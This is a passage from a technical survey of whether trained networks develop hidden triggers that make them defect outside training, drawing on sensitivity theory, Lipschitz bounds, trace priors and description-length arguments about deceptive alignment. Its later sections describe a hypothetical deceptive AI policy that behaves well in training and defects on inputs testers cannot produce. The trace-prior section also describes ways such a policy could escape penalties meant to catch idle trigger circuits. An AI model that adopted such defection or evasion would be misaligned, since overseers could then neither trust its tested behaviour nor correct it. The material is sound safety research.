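One task was to multiply two bits, with the combination (−1, −1) missing from training. The transformer learned approximately x₁ + x₂ − 1, which outputs −3 on the missing combination, where the correct answer is +1. Another task was to sum 15 products of three neighbouring bits, with the combination (−1, −1, −1) missing in one group of three. Exact min-degree interpolation would give a mean squared error of 8 over all strings, and the measured error was 8.14 ± 0.9.

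*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of these tasks. On the two-bit product, its standard transformer scored 100% on the seen inputs but 0% on the missing combination in all five runs. On three-bit majority, it averaged 60% on unseen inputs. The min-degree interpolator would score 50%, since it gets one of the two unseen combinations wrong.

In a further experiment, Abbe and colleagues used causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as is usual in models that generate text. The target was the product of two bits out of 16, one of them frozen at 1. The network learns a mixture of this product and the unfrozen bit alone, and the product's share of the mixture is called the leakage, c. Flipping the frozen bit to −1 multiplies the network's output by 1 − 2c. A factor of 1 means that the trigger has no effect,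 and −1 means complete defection.

| Bits in the product | Frozen bit | Leakage, no position embeddings | Output relative to clean | Leakage, with position embeddings | Output relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1st | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 15th and 16th | 16th | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 3rd and 9th | 3rd | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 15th and 16th | 15th | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

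Position embeddings tell a transformer where each token is in the input. In the other four placements, leakage was at most 0.02 with or without them.

These results are mostly reassuring about hidden triggers. Only one setting produced a mixture that reverses the clean policy's sign, and it barely does so. But two of the eight placements without position embeddings came close to an even mixture, though no training signal favoured the product.

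### Where the bias leaks or fades

The most striking exception occurs when every input bit matters. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on the product of four bits, with one bit frozen and no irrelevant bits in the input. It learned almost the full four-bit product, so flipping the frozen bit would reverse its output on nearly every input. This dependence on the frozen bit fell rapidly as they added a few irrelevant bits.

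Abbe and colleagues put another known exception in the same category. It comes from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which argues that transformers tend to learn whatever has a short program in RASP-L, a small language modelled on their internal operations. Abbe and colleagues report that in one of its experiments, a transformer trained on the AND of all its input bits did not learn the min-degree interpolator. They regard this as a boundary case because no bits were irrelevant. It still matters here because AND is itself a pattern trigger.

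Leakage also rose with the learning rate in a fully connected network with four hidden layers, but it stayed below one half at every rate that allowed stable training.

Inputs with more than two values cause more trouble, as Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe found in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024). In one of their examples the target is always 1 and the first coordinate is frozen at 1. The min-degree interpolator is the constant 1, but a random features model with a quadratic activation learns

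(2/5)x₁ + 3/5

The output falls to 0.2 if x₁ changes to −1, and to −0.2 if x₁ changes to −2. A transformer given the same task did learn the constant and ignored the frozen coordinate.

On another task, however, a transformer departed from the min-degree interpolator altogether. The inputs were −1, 0 or 1, the target was x₁x₂, and at least one of the two was always 1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1. With a moderate learning rate, the transformer learned a polynomial of degree 4 that is very nearly

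½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

On these inputs, this formula gives the smaller of x₁ and x₂. That is a simple rule by most standards, but not by degree.

"Low degree" can also mean different things for different architectures. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that some models learn a min-degree interpolator relative to their own building blocks, which need not be parities. Suppose, for example, that a network can respond only to the sum x₁ + x₂. If x₁ = 1 throughout training and the label is x₂, the network must learn to output −1 when the sum is 0. It must then defect at the unseen input (−1, +1), which has the same sum, by outputting −1 where the clean policy outputs +1.

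To change this outcome, Ma and colleagues added an adjustable mask to the attention scores to encourage interaction between the relevant bits. Accuracy on the missing combination of the two-bit product rose from 0% to 100%. It stayed at 0% with masks that didn't encode which bits were relevant. It also stayed at 0% when the starting weights produced the same attention pattern, because training erased the pattern. The min-degree bias is therefore a tendency of particular architectures, and a designer who knows the right structure can override it.

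### Arbitrary exceptions and learned goals

Suppose x₁ records whether training has ended. The policy x₁x₂ is then the clean policy with an arbitrary exception attached, and training doesn't reward the network for connecting x₁ to its output. The experiments suggest that networks usually don't connect them, at least on bit strings with many irrelevant bits. This is evidence against hidden exceptions that arise for no reason.

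*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) gives similar evidence for very unusual inputs. It reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. If the clean policy nearly always complies, that constant would be "comply". But a trigger input may differ from an ordinary one in a single bit, so this finding may not apply to it.

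A hidden goal need not be a clean policy plus an exception. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses an agent that is trained on labels that are always correct and could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on adversarial code. Neither policy can be described as the other plus an exception. The intended policy does not necessarily have the lower degree, and in the majority example it has the higher one.

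Networks can also apply learned preferences in situations that training never covered. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. It then placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. Training had not specified how to choose between the objects, but the choices were consistent. Scores similar to chess ratings, fitted to three quarters of the object pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

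The experiment shows that a network's behaviour on unseen inputs can follow from a preference it already has. When it does, the relevant question is which preference the training produced. These agents were small image-processing networks whose preferences weren't hidden, and the experiment doesn't show that deceptive goals arise.

Shared weights make this kind of transfer possible. Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified attention model trained only on short inputs. If each position has its own embedding, the model learns zero weight between positions that training never used. If the weights depend only on the distance between positions, what it learned at one position carries over to new ones. A goal that influences many ordinary decisions might similarly carry over to trigger inputs, although no theorem here covers that case.

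The frozen-bit experiments also can't test what happens when the trigger is useful for something else. A bit that never changes carries no information for any task, so representing it wouldn't help the network. But a language model that answers questions about dates has to represent dates anyway, so connecting the date to a decision might take only a small change. Fourier degree doesn't measure the size of that change, because it depends on the function and not on the algorithm that computes it.

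A few training examples from the unseen part can settle the ambiguity in principle. One input with x₁ = −1 and label x₂ stops x₁x₂ from fitting the data exactly. Chen and colleagues give a similar reason why a few long examples can help a model that otherwise trains on short ones. But if such inputs are too rare, errors on them barely affect average performance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can then produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. It also proves that training to minimise the worst-case regret, meaning the largest expected shortfall from the best achievable reward, is robust to this problem. In its experiments, current methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced policies with the wrong goal.

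## Worst-case sensitivity and other measures that register a rare trigger

A rare trigger can have little effect on a measure that averages over inputs. Worst-case sensitivity is the largest sensitivity at any single input, however rare that input is. The rare-trigger policy in the running example scores 20, and the clean policy scores 0. Policies with longer trigger patterns also score as more complex. Lengthening the pattern from 20 to 40 bits doubles worst-case sensitivity, while average sensitivity falls by a factor of about 524,000.

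### A lower bound for every trigger set

Two inputs are neighbours if they differ in one bit. Any trigger set of probability α, whether or not a fixed pattern defines it, contains an input with at least log₂(1/α) neighbours outside the set.

To prove this, consider a non-empty set of inputs in which every member has at least d neighbours in the set. We show by induction on d that the set has at least 2ᵈ members. This is obvious for d = 0. For larger d, pick two neighbouring members and split the set by the bit on which they differ. Both parts are non-empty, and each member loses at most one neighbour, so it still has at least d − 1 neighbours in its own part. By induction, each part has at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ members, so the whole set has at least 2ᵈ.

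Suppose that no trigger input has more than m neighbours outside the trigger set. Each trigger input then has at least n − m neighbours inside the set, so the set contains at least 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ of the 2ⁿ inputs. This means α is at least 2⁻ᵐ, so m is at least log₂(1/α). *Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues, 2015) proves the same bound and shows that only fixed patterns attain it exactly.

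If the clean policy isn't constant, some of these neighbours may not count. When a bit flip leads out of the trigger set, the output of f changes unless the output of f₀ changes too. At any input, f₀ changes on at most as many flips as its own worst-case sensitivity, so

worst-case sensitivity of f ≥ log₂(1/α) − worst-case sensitivity of f₀

The edge-isoperimetric inequality, the source of the earlier lower bound on average sensitivity, is a stronger result about the same neighbours. As given in *Stability versions of Erdős-Ko-Rado type theorems, via isoperimetry* (2016), it says that any set A of inputs has at least

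|A| log₂(2ⁿ/|A|)

edges leading out of it. Dividing by |A| shows that trigger inputs have at least log₂(1/α) outside neighbours on average, so the most sensitive trigger input need not be unusual. Average sensitivity counts each of these edges from both ends and divides by the number of all inputs, which is how 20 edges per trigger input become an average of 0.000038. Ellis, Keller and Lifshitz (2016), in *On the Structure of Subsets of the Discrete Cube*, prove that a set with close to the minimum number of outgoing edges must be close to one that attains the minimum. For sets of probability 2⁻ᵏ, those are the fixed patterns of k bits.

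Subtracting the clean policy's sensitivity can make the bound negative and therefore uninformative. This happens for a 20-bit trigger if the clean policy is 100-bit MAJORITY, which has a worst-case sensitivity of 51. The actual increase can also be very small. If the trigger pattern has ten 1s and ten 0s, reversing MAJORITY on the trigger set raises its worst-case sensitivity only from 51 to 52, whereas a pattern of twenty 0s raises it to 71. Worst-case sensitivity is therefore a clear sign of a rare trigger only if the clean policy has no abrupt boundaries of its own.

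It also depends on how rare the trigger is among all bit strings rather than in training. In the frozen-bit example, the trigger covers half of all strings, so log₂(1/α) is only 1. The worst-case sensitivity is 1 for the clean policy x₂ and 2 for the defecting policy x₁x₂. A limit low enough to exclude x₁x₂ would also exclude almost every other function that depends on more than one bit.

### What low worst-case sensitivity would guarantee

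If we somehow knew that a policy had low worst-case sensitivity, ordinary testing could rule out rare triggers. Suppose the clean policy always complies and the policy being tested has worst-case sensitivity of at most 10. If the tested policy ever defects, it defects on at least one in 1,024 inputs, and the chance that 10,000 random tests all miss the defections is about one in 17,500. The guarantee is weaker if the clean policy isn't constant. Gopalan and colleagues note that two different functions with worst-case sensitivity at most s disagree on at least a fraction 2⁻²ˢ of inputs, which is about one in a million for s = 10.

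They also prove that a function with worst-case sensitivity s is determined by its values on any Hamming ball of radius 2s, which is the set of inputs within 2s bit flips of some central input. An input 2s + 1 flips from the centre has 2s + 1 neighbours inside the ball, one for each flip that can be undone, and their outputs are known. At most s of these neighbours can have a different output from the input, so its output must be the majority value among them. The same argument then applies to inputs one flip further out, and so on across the whole cube.

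For s = 2 on 100-bit inputs, the ball has radius 4 and contains about 4.1 million strings. A policy with this sensitivity that complied on all of them would comply on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. At s = 20, the value for the running example, the radius is 40 and the ball contains about 3.6×10²⁸ strings, which is too many to check.

Low worst-case sensitivity also prevents isolated defections. Gopalan and colleagues show that flipping each bit of an input with probability δ changes the output with probability less than 2δs, whatever the input. For s = 5 and δ = 1%, a policy that defects on an input must also defect on more than 90% of its noisy copies. The average-case bounds on noise don't prevent isolated defections, because they allow a policy to behave in any way on a small enough set of inputs.

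Friedgut's junta theorem has a similar weakness, since the junta can omit the bits that control a rare trigger. Simon proved an exact version for worst-case sensitivity, which Gopalan and colleagues quote. A function with worst-case sensitivity s depends on at most s·4ˢ bits. For s = 2, at most 32 bits determine the output on every input, including rare ones. For s = 3, the bound is 192 bits, so it doesn't rule out any function on 100-bit inputs.

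When Gopalan and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that low worst-case sensitivity implies low degree. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved it:

degree of f ≤ (worst-case sensitivity of f)²

The running example is far from this limit, since its degree and worst-case sensitivity are both 20. One function that reaches the limit divides 100 bits into ten groups of ten and outputs 1 if every group contains at least one 1. It has worst-case sensitivity 10 and degree 100.

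Huang's proof takes about a page. Gotsman and Linial had shown in 1992 that the inequality holds if every set of more than half the corners of the n-dimensional cube includes a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set. To prove that every such set does, Huang took the matrix that records which corners are neighbours and changed some of its 1s to −1s so that its square is n times the identity. Half of the new matrix's eigenvalues are then √n and half are −√n. A standard theorem on eigenvalues implies that the submatrix for any set of more than half the corners has an eigenvalue of at least √n, which is possible only if some corner in the set has at least √n neighbours there.

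The result also limits block sensitivity, which is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that flipping any one whole group changes the output. Huang's bound for this is s⁴. Block sensitivity is the more natural measure for text because, if a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens is coded in bits, replacing one token can flip up to 15 of them. In any given text, the number of positions where some replacement token would change the output is at most the block sensitivity.

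### Training allows abrupt changes

These guarantees aren't reassuring, because training doesn't keep worst-case sensitivity low. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 random strings of 100 bits labelled by MAJORITY, and every model learned the function perfectly. MAJORITY on 100 bits has a worst-case sensitivity of 51, more than twice that of the running example.

This rules out a hard limit at 20, but a weaker preference could still exist. About 16% of random strings are at MAJORITY's boundary, where flipping one bit can change the output, so learning an abrupt change there reduced the training loss. Learning to respond to a trigger that never appears in training would not reduce it.

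Image classifiers' outputs change abruptly in ways that the data does not require. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a standard network that correctly classifies 94.78% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, its accuracy fell to 0%.

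To explain this, they studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. In the standard network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given image. In a simplified model that treats the set as a randomly placed ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

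Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in a vision transformer from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The set of images it matched strongly to a prompt had more than 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, even when the prompt was random letters. Among 18 image classifiers, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust had sets with far more dimensions than the set of real photographs.

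These findings are compatible with the low sensitivity to random noise that Vasudeva and colleagues measured in image transformers. Random noise seldom points in the direction an attacker would choose, so a network can be stable under noise and still have a misclassified image very close to every correctly classified one. An attacker making an adversarial example usually adjusts many pixels to suit one image, whereas the fixed trigger in the running example works on any input. Adversarial examples are still strong evidence that ordinary training does not prevent high worst-case sensitivity, because the network's output changes abruptly right next to inputs it handles well.

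*Brittlebench* (2026) measures how rewording a prompt affects language models' accuracy. Every model tested lost accuracy under some changes to the prompts' surface form, and commercial frontier models were about as susceptible as open-weight ones. The tests covered only a sample of possible changes, so a search for the worst change could only find equal or larger effects.

### Transformer bounds that hold for every input

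One theoretical limit on transformers does cover rare inputs. With a positive constant ε in layer norm, fixed weights can't compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin on long enough inputs, which excludes triggers and FIRST alike. What matters in practice is how long "long enough" is. In the version by Kövér and colleagues, the change in the final activations is at most

C × (blowup at the input) × (blowup at its neighbour) / n

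where C depends on the weights and the architecture. Each blowup is at most

(1 + 1/√ε)ᴸ

for a network with L layers. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and 12 layers, this is 317¹², or about 10³⁰, and the formula contains two such factors. Their product is about 10⁶⁰. Even if C were 1, the bound would exclude nothing until inputs reached something like 10⁶⁰ bits.

C is also likely to be enormous. Hahn and Rofin's formula for C includes the factor exp(4dS), where d is the number of entries in each activation vector and S is a sum of attention-weight norms. If d is 768 and S is only 1, this factor is e³⁰⁷², or about 10¹³³⁴. They cite earlier work showing that some exponential dependence on the attention weights is unavoidable in a bound that covers every input.

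The general bound is so loose because it must allow for attention concentrated almost entirely on a few positions. Attention scores pass through an exponential function, so large enough scores can produce this concentration, as when a transformer computes OR or copies the first bit. Hahn and Rofin also point out that 1/n bounds of this kind wrongly suggest that FIRST is hard to learn.

Kövér and colleagues also bound the number of functions that a transformer with ε > 0 can compute with a fixed margin. The limit doesn't grow with input length, whereas the number of possible triggers does, so a given architecture can implement only a tiny share of the triggers on very long inputs. But the limit is exponential in the number of parameters, M. If the base is 2 and M is 100 million, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. There are only about 2⁸⁹ 20-bit patterns on 100-bit inputs, so the limit leaves room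 for all of them.

### Enforcing smoothness during training

Developers can enforce a network's smoothness instead of hoping that training preserves it. They usually constrain the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. This constant is the counterpart of worst-case sensitivity for continuous inputs.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the size of every weight matrix throughout training, which guarantees an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A small image classifier trained this way had a bound of 15.2 and matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary one whose bound was 7,618.8. It also stayed accurate under larger adversarial changes.

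A language model with 145 million parameters lost much more accuracy. With a bound below 10, its accuracy on internet text was 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, the bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. The true Lipschitz constant may be far lower, because the method multiplies the layers' worst cases, which may never occur together. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. This suggests that the constrained model is much smoother on ordinary text, but it isn't evidence about other inputs.

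Even a strict Lipschitz bound might not exclude a trigger of one unusual token. In the toy embeddings with random entries of +1 and −1, two tokens differ by 2 in about half their entries, a root-mean-square difference of about 1.4. The output must change by 2 to go from "comply" to "defect", so a Lipschitz constant of about 1.4 at that position is enough for one token to reverse it. A trigger is hard for a smooth network to respond to strongly only if it is a small change in the coordinates the network uses.

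### Penalising circuits that stay idle in training

The measures so far depend only on a policy's outputs, or on limits that apply to the whole network. In the post *Training Trace Priors*, Jermyn proposed looking at how the policy computes its outputs. If a system defects only after training, the parts that make it defect should be inactive during training, because otherwise training would have removed them.

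Jermyn describes the idea for circuits of logic gates, which output 0 or 1. A trace records what every gate outputs on the training inputs. The simplest version of the prior favours circuits whose gates output 0 and 1 about equally often and penalises gates that are nearly constant.

This version would also penalise useful parts that are rarely needed. Jermyn's example is an image classifier that sees many cats and few dogs. A separate dog detector would usually be inactive, so the prior would push the network to mix it with the cat detector, which could make the network harder to understand. Jermyn therefore prefers a version that only requires each gate to produce each output at least q times in training. As the training set grows, the same q allows for rarer events.

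The penalty could be small in the running example, where a circuit can detect the 20-bit pattern with 19 two-input AND gates. Ten gates check pairs of bits, five combine those results into groups of four, and so on up to the full 20. Suppose training uses a million random inputs and q is 100.

| Bits checked by the gate | Number of gates | Expected times it outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 250,000 |
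| 4 | 5 | 62,500 |
| 8 | 2 | 3,906 |
| 16 | 1 | 15 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last two of the 19 gates fall short, so the prior penalises only those. With q = 10, it would probably penalise just one.

If the 20 bits signalled a rare emergency and the right response was to shut down, a clean policy could need exactly the same gates as the trigger and would then incur the same penalty. Developers could remove the penalty by adding emergencies to the training data, which would also test the response. Adding cases of the trigger would likewise expose the defection. But developers would have to know which rare cases to add, and a system that handles many kinds of emergency would need at least q examples of each.

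Some triggers would escape the penalty altogether. In the frozen-bit example, a single XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, can compute x₁x₂. The gate is active throughout training because its output varies with x₂ even while x₁ stays fixed. The only constant signal is the input x₁, and Jermyn suggests exempting constant inputs because useful computations may need them.

A commenter on the post described a more general way around the prior. It uses two copies of the circuit, with every gate in one copy outputting the opposite of its partner in the other. Some variable feature of the input decides which copy performs the computation and which role each gate plays. Every gate then outputs 1 half the time, whatever the circuit computes. Jermyn accepted the construction but noted that it doubles the circuit's size, which a separate size penalty could discourage. A bigger worry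 was a network that works like an interpreter, running a program in steps. The check for whether training has ended could then happen at different gates for different inputs, with little overhead. Jermyn concluded that the specific priors were probably not very helpful on their own and might provide only a few bits of pressure against deception.

Applying the idea to neural networks is harder still. The same commenter argued that the neurons in a newly initialised network are already unevenly active, so a strong penalty on unevenness would interfere with learning from the start. The network might first have to find a way to satisfy the penalty, and by the time it was capable of deception, the penalty would no longer have an effect. Jermyn agreed that this was a problem for the version that favours equal outputs, but not for the one based on q.

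Another commenter suggested weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. At 0.001% per step, a weight that training doesn't restore halves in about 69,000 steps, so a trigger circuit that training never used would gradually disappear. But weight decay has much less effect on a trigger that relies on weights the network also needs for ordinary tasks, since training keeps restoring them.

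A further objection is that hidden behaviour may not need idle parts. A network trained only on single-digit addition might use the same machinery to answer 10 + 2 correctly. Similarly, a system could defect on a new input by applying the goals and reasoning that produced its good behaviour in training. All of its gates would have been active then, so a trace prior would have no idle gates to penalise.

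## Description length: how many bits a trigger costs

A trigger's description length depends on how hard the trigger is to state, not on how often it fires. A condition that fits in a few words adds few bits whether it covers half of all inputs or one in a trillion. Description length can therefore distinguish an arbitrary trigger from a natural one, which sensitivity and degree can't. It also allows for a policy that defects under the right conditions without storing a trigger.

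### Cheap and expensive triggers

Suppose a program for the rare-trigger policy consists of the clean policy's program plus an instruction of the form "if this condition holds, defect". For a pattern of 20 bits out of 100, the condition must specify which bits matter and what value each one must have. There are C(100, 20), or about 5.4×10²⁰, ways to choose the bits and 2²⁰ ways to choose their values. The condition therefore takes

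log₂ C(100, 20) + 20 ≈ 69 + 20 = 89 bits

Some 20-bit patterns have far shorter descriptions. "The first 20 bits are all 0" is a run of equal bits. A run of that length can start at any of 81 positions and can consist of 0s or 1s, which makes 162 possibilities and takes about 7 bits. (Both figures leave out the few bits for the pattern's size and for the kind of condition.)

| Trigger, with a constant clean policy | α | Average sensitivity | Worst-case sensitivity | Bits to state it |
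|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 bits are all 0 | 1 in a million | 3.8×10⁻⁵ | 20 | about 7 |
| 20 arbitrary bits match | 1 in a million | 3.8×10⁻⁵ | 20 | 89 |
| First 40 bits are all 0 | 1 in a trillion | 7.3×10⁻¹¹ | 40 | about 7 |
| 40 arbitrary bits match | 1 in a trillion | 7.3×10⁻¹¹ | 40 | 133 |
| 2⁸⁰ strings chosen at random | 1 in a million | 0.00019 | 100 | 2.6×10²⁵ |

The two 20-bit patterns have the same trigger probability, sensitivities and Fourier weight at every degree, but one takes about 13 times as many bits to describe as the other. The random set has only five times the average sensitivity of either pattern, but its description is too long for any computer to store.

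Rarity and description length aren't simply related either. The rarest possible trigger is a single string, which takes 100 bits to write down. An arbitrary 40-bit pattern takes more bits to describe, although it fires on 2⁶⁰ times as many inputs.

### When a trigger earns its bits

Bits spent on a trigger can still shorten a description overall. A two-part code, a standard tool for choosing between hypotheses, adds up

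bits for the policy + bits for the training labels, given the policy

If the policy predicts every label, the second part is zero. If not, it includes a list of the exceptions.

If a few of a million training inputs contain the trigger and carry the label "defect", the clean policy must list them as exceptions. Listing one exception takes about 20 bits, because log₂ of a million is 19.9. Listing four takes 75 bits, and listing five takes 93. An arbitrary 20-bit trigger takes 89 bits to describe, so the trigger rule becomes shorter than the list at about the fifth exception. If the trigger is "the first 20 bits are all 0", the rule is shorter than the list with only one exception.

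A learner that minimised this total would thus start treating the defections as a rule once they made up about five in a million examples. By comparison, the best linear function of the bits needed a planted 20-bit pattern to appear in 4.5% of the training data.

If no training input contains the trigger, both policies predict the same labels, and the second part of the code is the same for each. An explicit trigger then adds its full length to the total. A learner that always chose the shortest total would pick the clean policy, even over the policy with the 7-bit trigger. If some training inputs contain the trigger but are labeled "comply", the code for the rare-trigger policy must also include a list of corrections.

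### There are many triggers

Real training might be less strict. Suppose it picks each policy with probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the policy's length in bits. Each extra bit then halves the odds, so an arbitrary 20-bit trigger makes a policy about a million times less likely than the same policy without it, before counting the bits for the conditional.

But those are the odds against one trigger chosen in advance, and there are 5.6×10²⁶ such triggers. Write c for the bits taken up by the conditional and the bad behaviour, and L(T) for the bits that state a trigger T. Added together, the policies with triggers have this weight relative to the clean policy:

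2⁻ᶜ × (the sum of 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵀ⁾ over all triggers T) ≤ 2⁻ᶜ

If no trigger's description is the beginning of another's, the sum is at most 1, and it equals 1 if the code wastes no bits. The 89 bits therefore cancel when we sum over all triggers. If c is 10, having some trigger is about a thousand times less likely than having none, which is a much smaller penalty than 89 bits would impose.

Counting whole programs gives the same answer. Among strings of 1,000 bits, a 50-bit program for the clean policy leaves 950 bits free, so 2⁹⁵⁰ strings implement it. Adding a 10-bit conditional and an 89-bit trigger leaves 851 bits free. There are about 2⁸⁹ possible triggers, so roughly 2⁹⁴⁰ strings implement a policy with one of them. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* used this equivalence to defend the argument about goals, reasoning that "The goal is" is a shorter string than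 "The goal is helpfulness" and that whatever random bits come next will supply a goal.

This is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of a class with the simplicity of its members. The hypothesis "the policy has some trigger" takes few bits to state, even though each policy in the class may take many.

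Ordinary training data rule out some policies in the class, mostly those whose triggers fire relatively often. A million random inputs labelled "comply" rule out about 61% of 20-bit patterns, and ten million rule out all but one in 14,000. The same ten million rule out only about one 40-bit pattern in 110,000. Training therefore shifts the remaining weight toward rarer triggers.

Nearly all of those 5.6×10²⁶ patterns have no connection to the end of training or to any goal a system might have. A policy with a particular dangerous trigger still needs enough bits to specify that trigger. The counting reply is therefore a decent reason to expect odd exceptions somewhere in the input space, but a much weaker reason to expect a hidden plan.

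### Counting functions or counting programs

Belrose and Pope think the reasoning behind counting arguments of this kind also leads to false conclusions. Their example is a network trained to add two four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Nearly every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. A count of functions therefore implies that the network will fail on new problems, but in practice such networks generalise.

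They also describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that rules out the possibility that networks cannot represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new data. Those networks lay close to the path that ordinary training followed, yet ordinary training ended at a network with 98.5% test accuracy.

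Evan Hubinger, first author on the paper that named deceptive alignment, replied under the post that the mistake was counting functions instead of algorithms. A table of the 992 answers takes at least 14,000 bits, at 14.3 bits per answer. A program for addition is far shorter, so far more long strings begin with it than with the table. On this count the network should generalise, and it does.

The same reasoning applies against a second parody by Belrose and Pope, in which overfitting looks simple because an overfitting network can output a constant everywhere outside the training set. The constant takes few bits to specify, but the network still has to store a table of the training data.

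Under Hubinger's count, the argument does survive these examples, but the count predicts generalisation with possible rare exceptions. For example, a function might add correctly on every problem but one. Specifying the exception takes 27 bits for the problem and 14 for the wrong answer, plus the bits for the conditional. There are about 2⁴¹ such functions, which offsets the 41 bits, so as a group they are penalised only for the conditional. If one of them emerged from training, a test on 10,000 problems would miss the error 9,999 times in 10,000, so evidence that networks generalise well on average can't rule it out.

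By the end of the exchange, the participants agreed more than their tone suggests. Hubinger said he would be happy to count settings of a real network's parameters, but that nobody understands that space well enough to do it effectively. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had criticised Hubinger's reasoning, said this was basically his own position. Belrose rejected reasoning from indifference altogether and wanted to use the actual distribution of a network's starting weights. All these views depend on how likely random weights are to implement the clean policy or the triggered one, and description length is at best a proxy for that likelihood.

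### Policies that work out when to defect

The 89 bits encode a trigger written into the policy. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the edited transcript of a talk, describes a policy that works without a written-in trigger. Hubinger divides a capable model into a world model, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective. Any policy that does well on a hard task needs roughly the same world model and planning procedure, so the description lengths of such policies differ mainly because of their objectives.

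A policy that directly holds the intended objective must contain a full statement of it, which could be long. A deceptive policy can have almost any long-term goal, including a short one such as collecting gold coins. It infers that doing well in training will let it collect more coins later, so it behaves well until it concludes that defecting would get it more coins. The set of inputs that trigger defection could be extremely intricate, but the program doesn't need to list them, because the trigger follows from the short goal and from knowledge that the clean policy also needs.

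Suppose, using invented numbers, that the intended objective takes 1,000 bits to write out in full but only 50 bits to point to if the world model already contains it.

| Policy | Bits beyond the shared parts |
|---|---|
| Clean, objective written out in full | 1,000 |
| Clean, pointer to the objective | 50 |
| Clean pointer, with an arbitrary 20-bit trigger added | 149 |
| Another long-term goal, no stored trigger | perhaps 1 to 50, plus any extra reasoning |

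Storing a trigger always makes the clean policy longer. But the policy in the last row may be shorter than either clean policy, in which case it scores better under the two-part code even though it will defect.

Such a policy could also defect only on inputs that nobody can produce in a test. In a reply to a comment on the talk, Hubinger pointed out that recognising an input can be much easier than generating one. For example, to recognise the factors of RSA-2048, a program needs only a multiplication routine and the 2,048-bit number, which a model trained on a lot of text might already have memorised.

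Robert Kirk objected in another comment on the talk that the deceptive policy needs more than its short objective. To behave well in training, it must also represent the training objective in its world model and be able to refer to it when planning. An aligned policy could use the same reference as its goal, which would remove most of the deceptive policy's advantage. Kirk also doubted that turning a short-term goal into a long-term one is as small a change as Hubinger suggests. I find no answer to the first objection in Hubinger's three-part picture, where he says only that the pointer may be hard to specify.

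This is difficult because "what the instructions mean" and "what the head of the company says" can agree through most of training and differ later.

Hubinger concedes that one plausible bias, a preference for fast programs, would favour the clean policy over a deceptive one, which needs extra computation to reason from its own goal to good behaviour each time it runs. He doubts that developers could rely on it. In an experiment on translation models of different sizes, the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new data, which he takes as a sign that strong pressure for speed makes networks generalise badly.

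### What a few bits are worth

Hubinger describes the gap between deceptive and clean policies as the number of bits by which developers start out "underwater". A modest change to training might be enough to overcome a gap of 10 bits, but with a gap of 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training from the ground up. He doesn't claim to know which figure is closer to the real gap.

Carlsmith's rough estimate of the gap is small. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, a 50-bit label is enough to tell them apart, so specifying an average one takes at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a deceptive policy with the simplest possible goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Reasoning about when to defect might also use parameters, which would shrink or reverse the saving.

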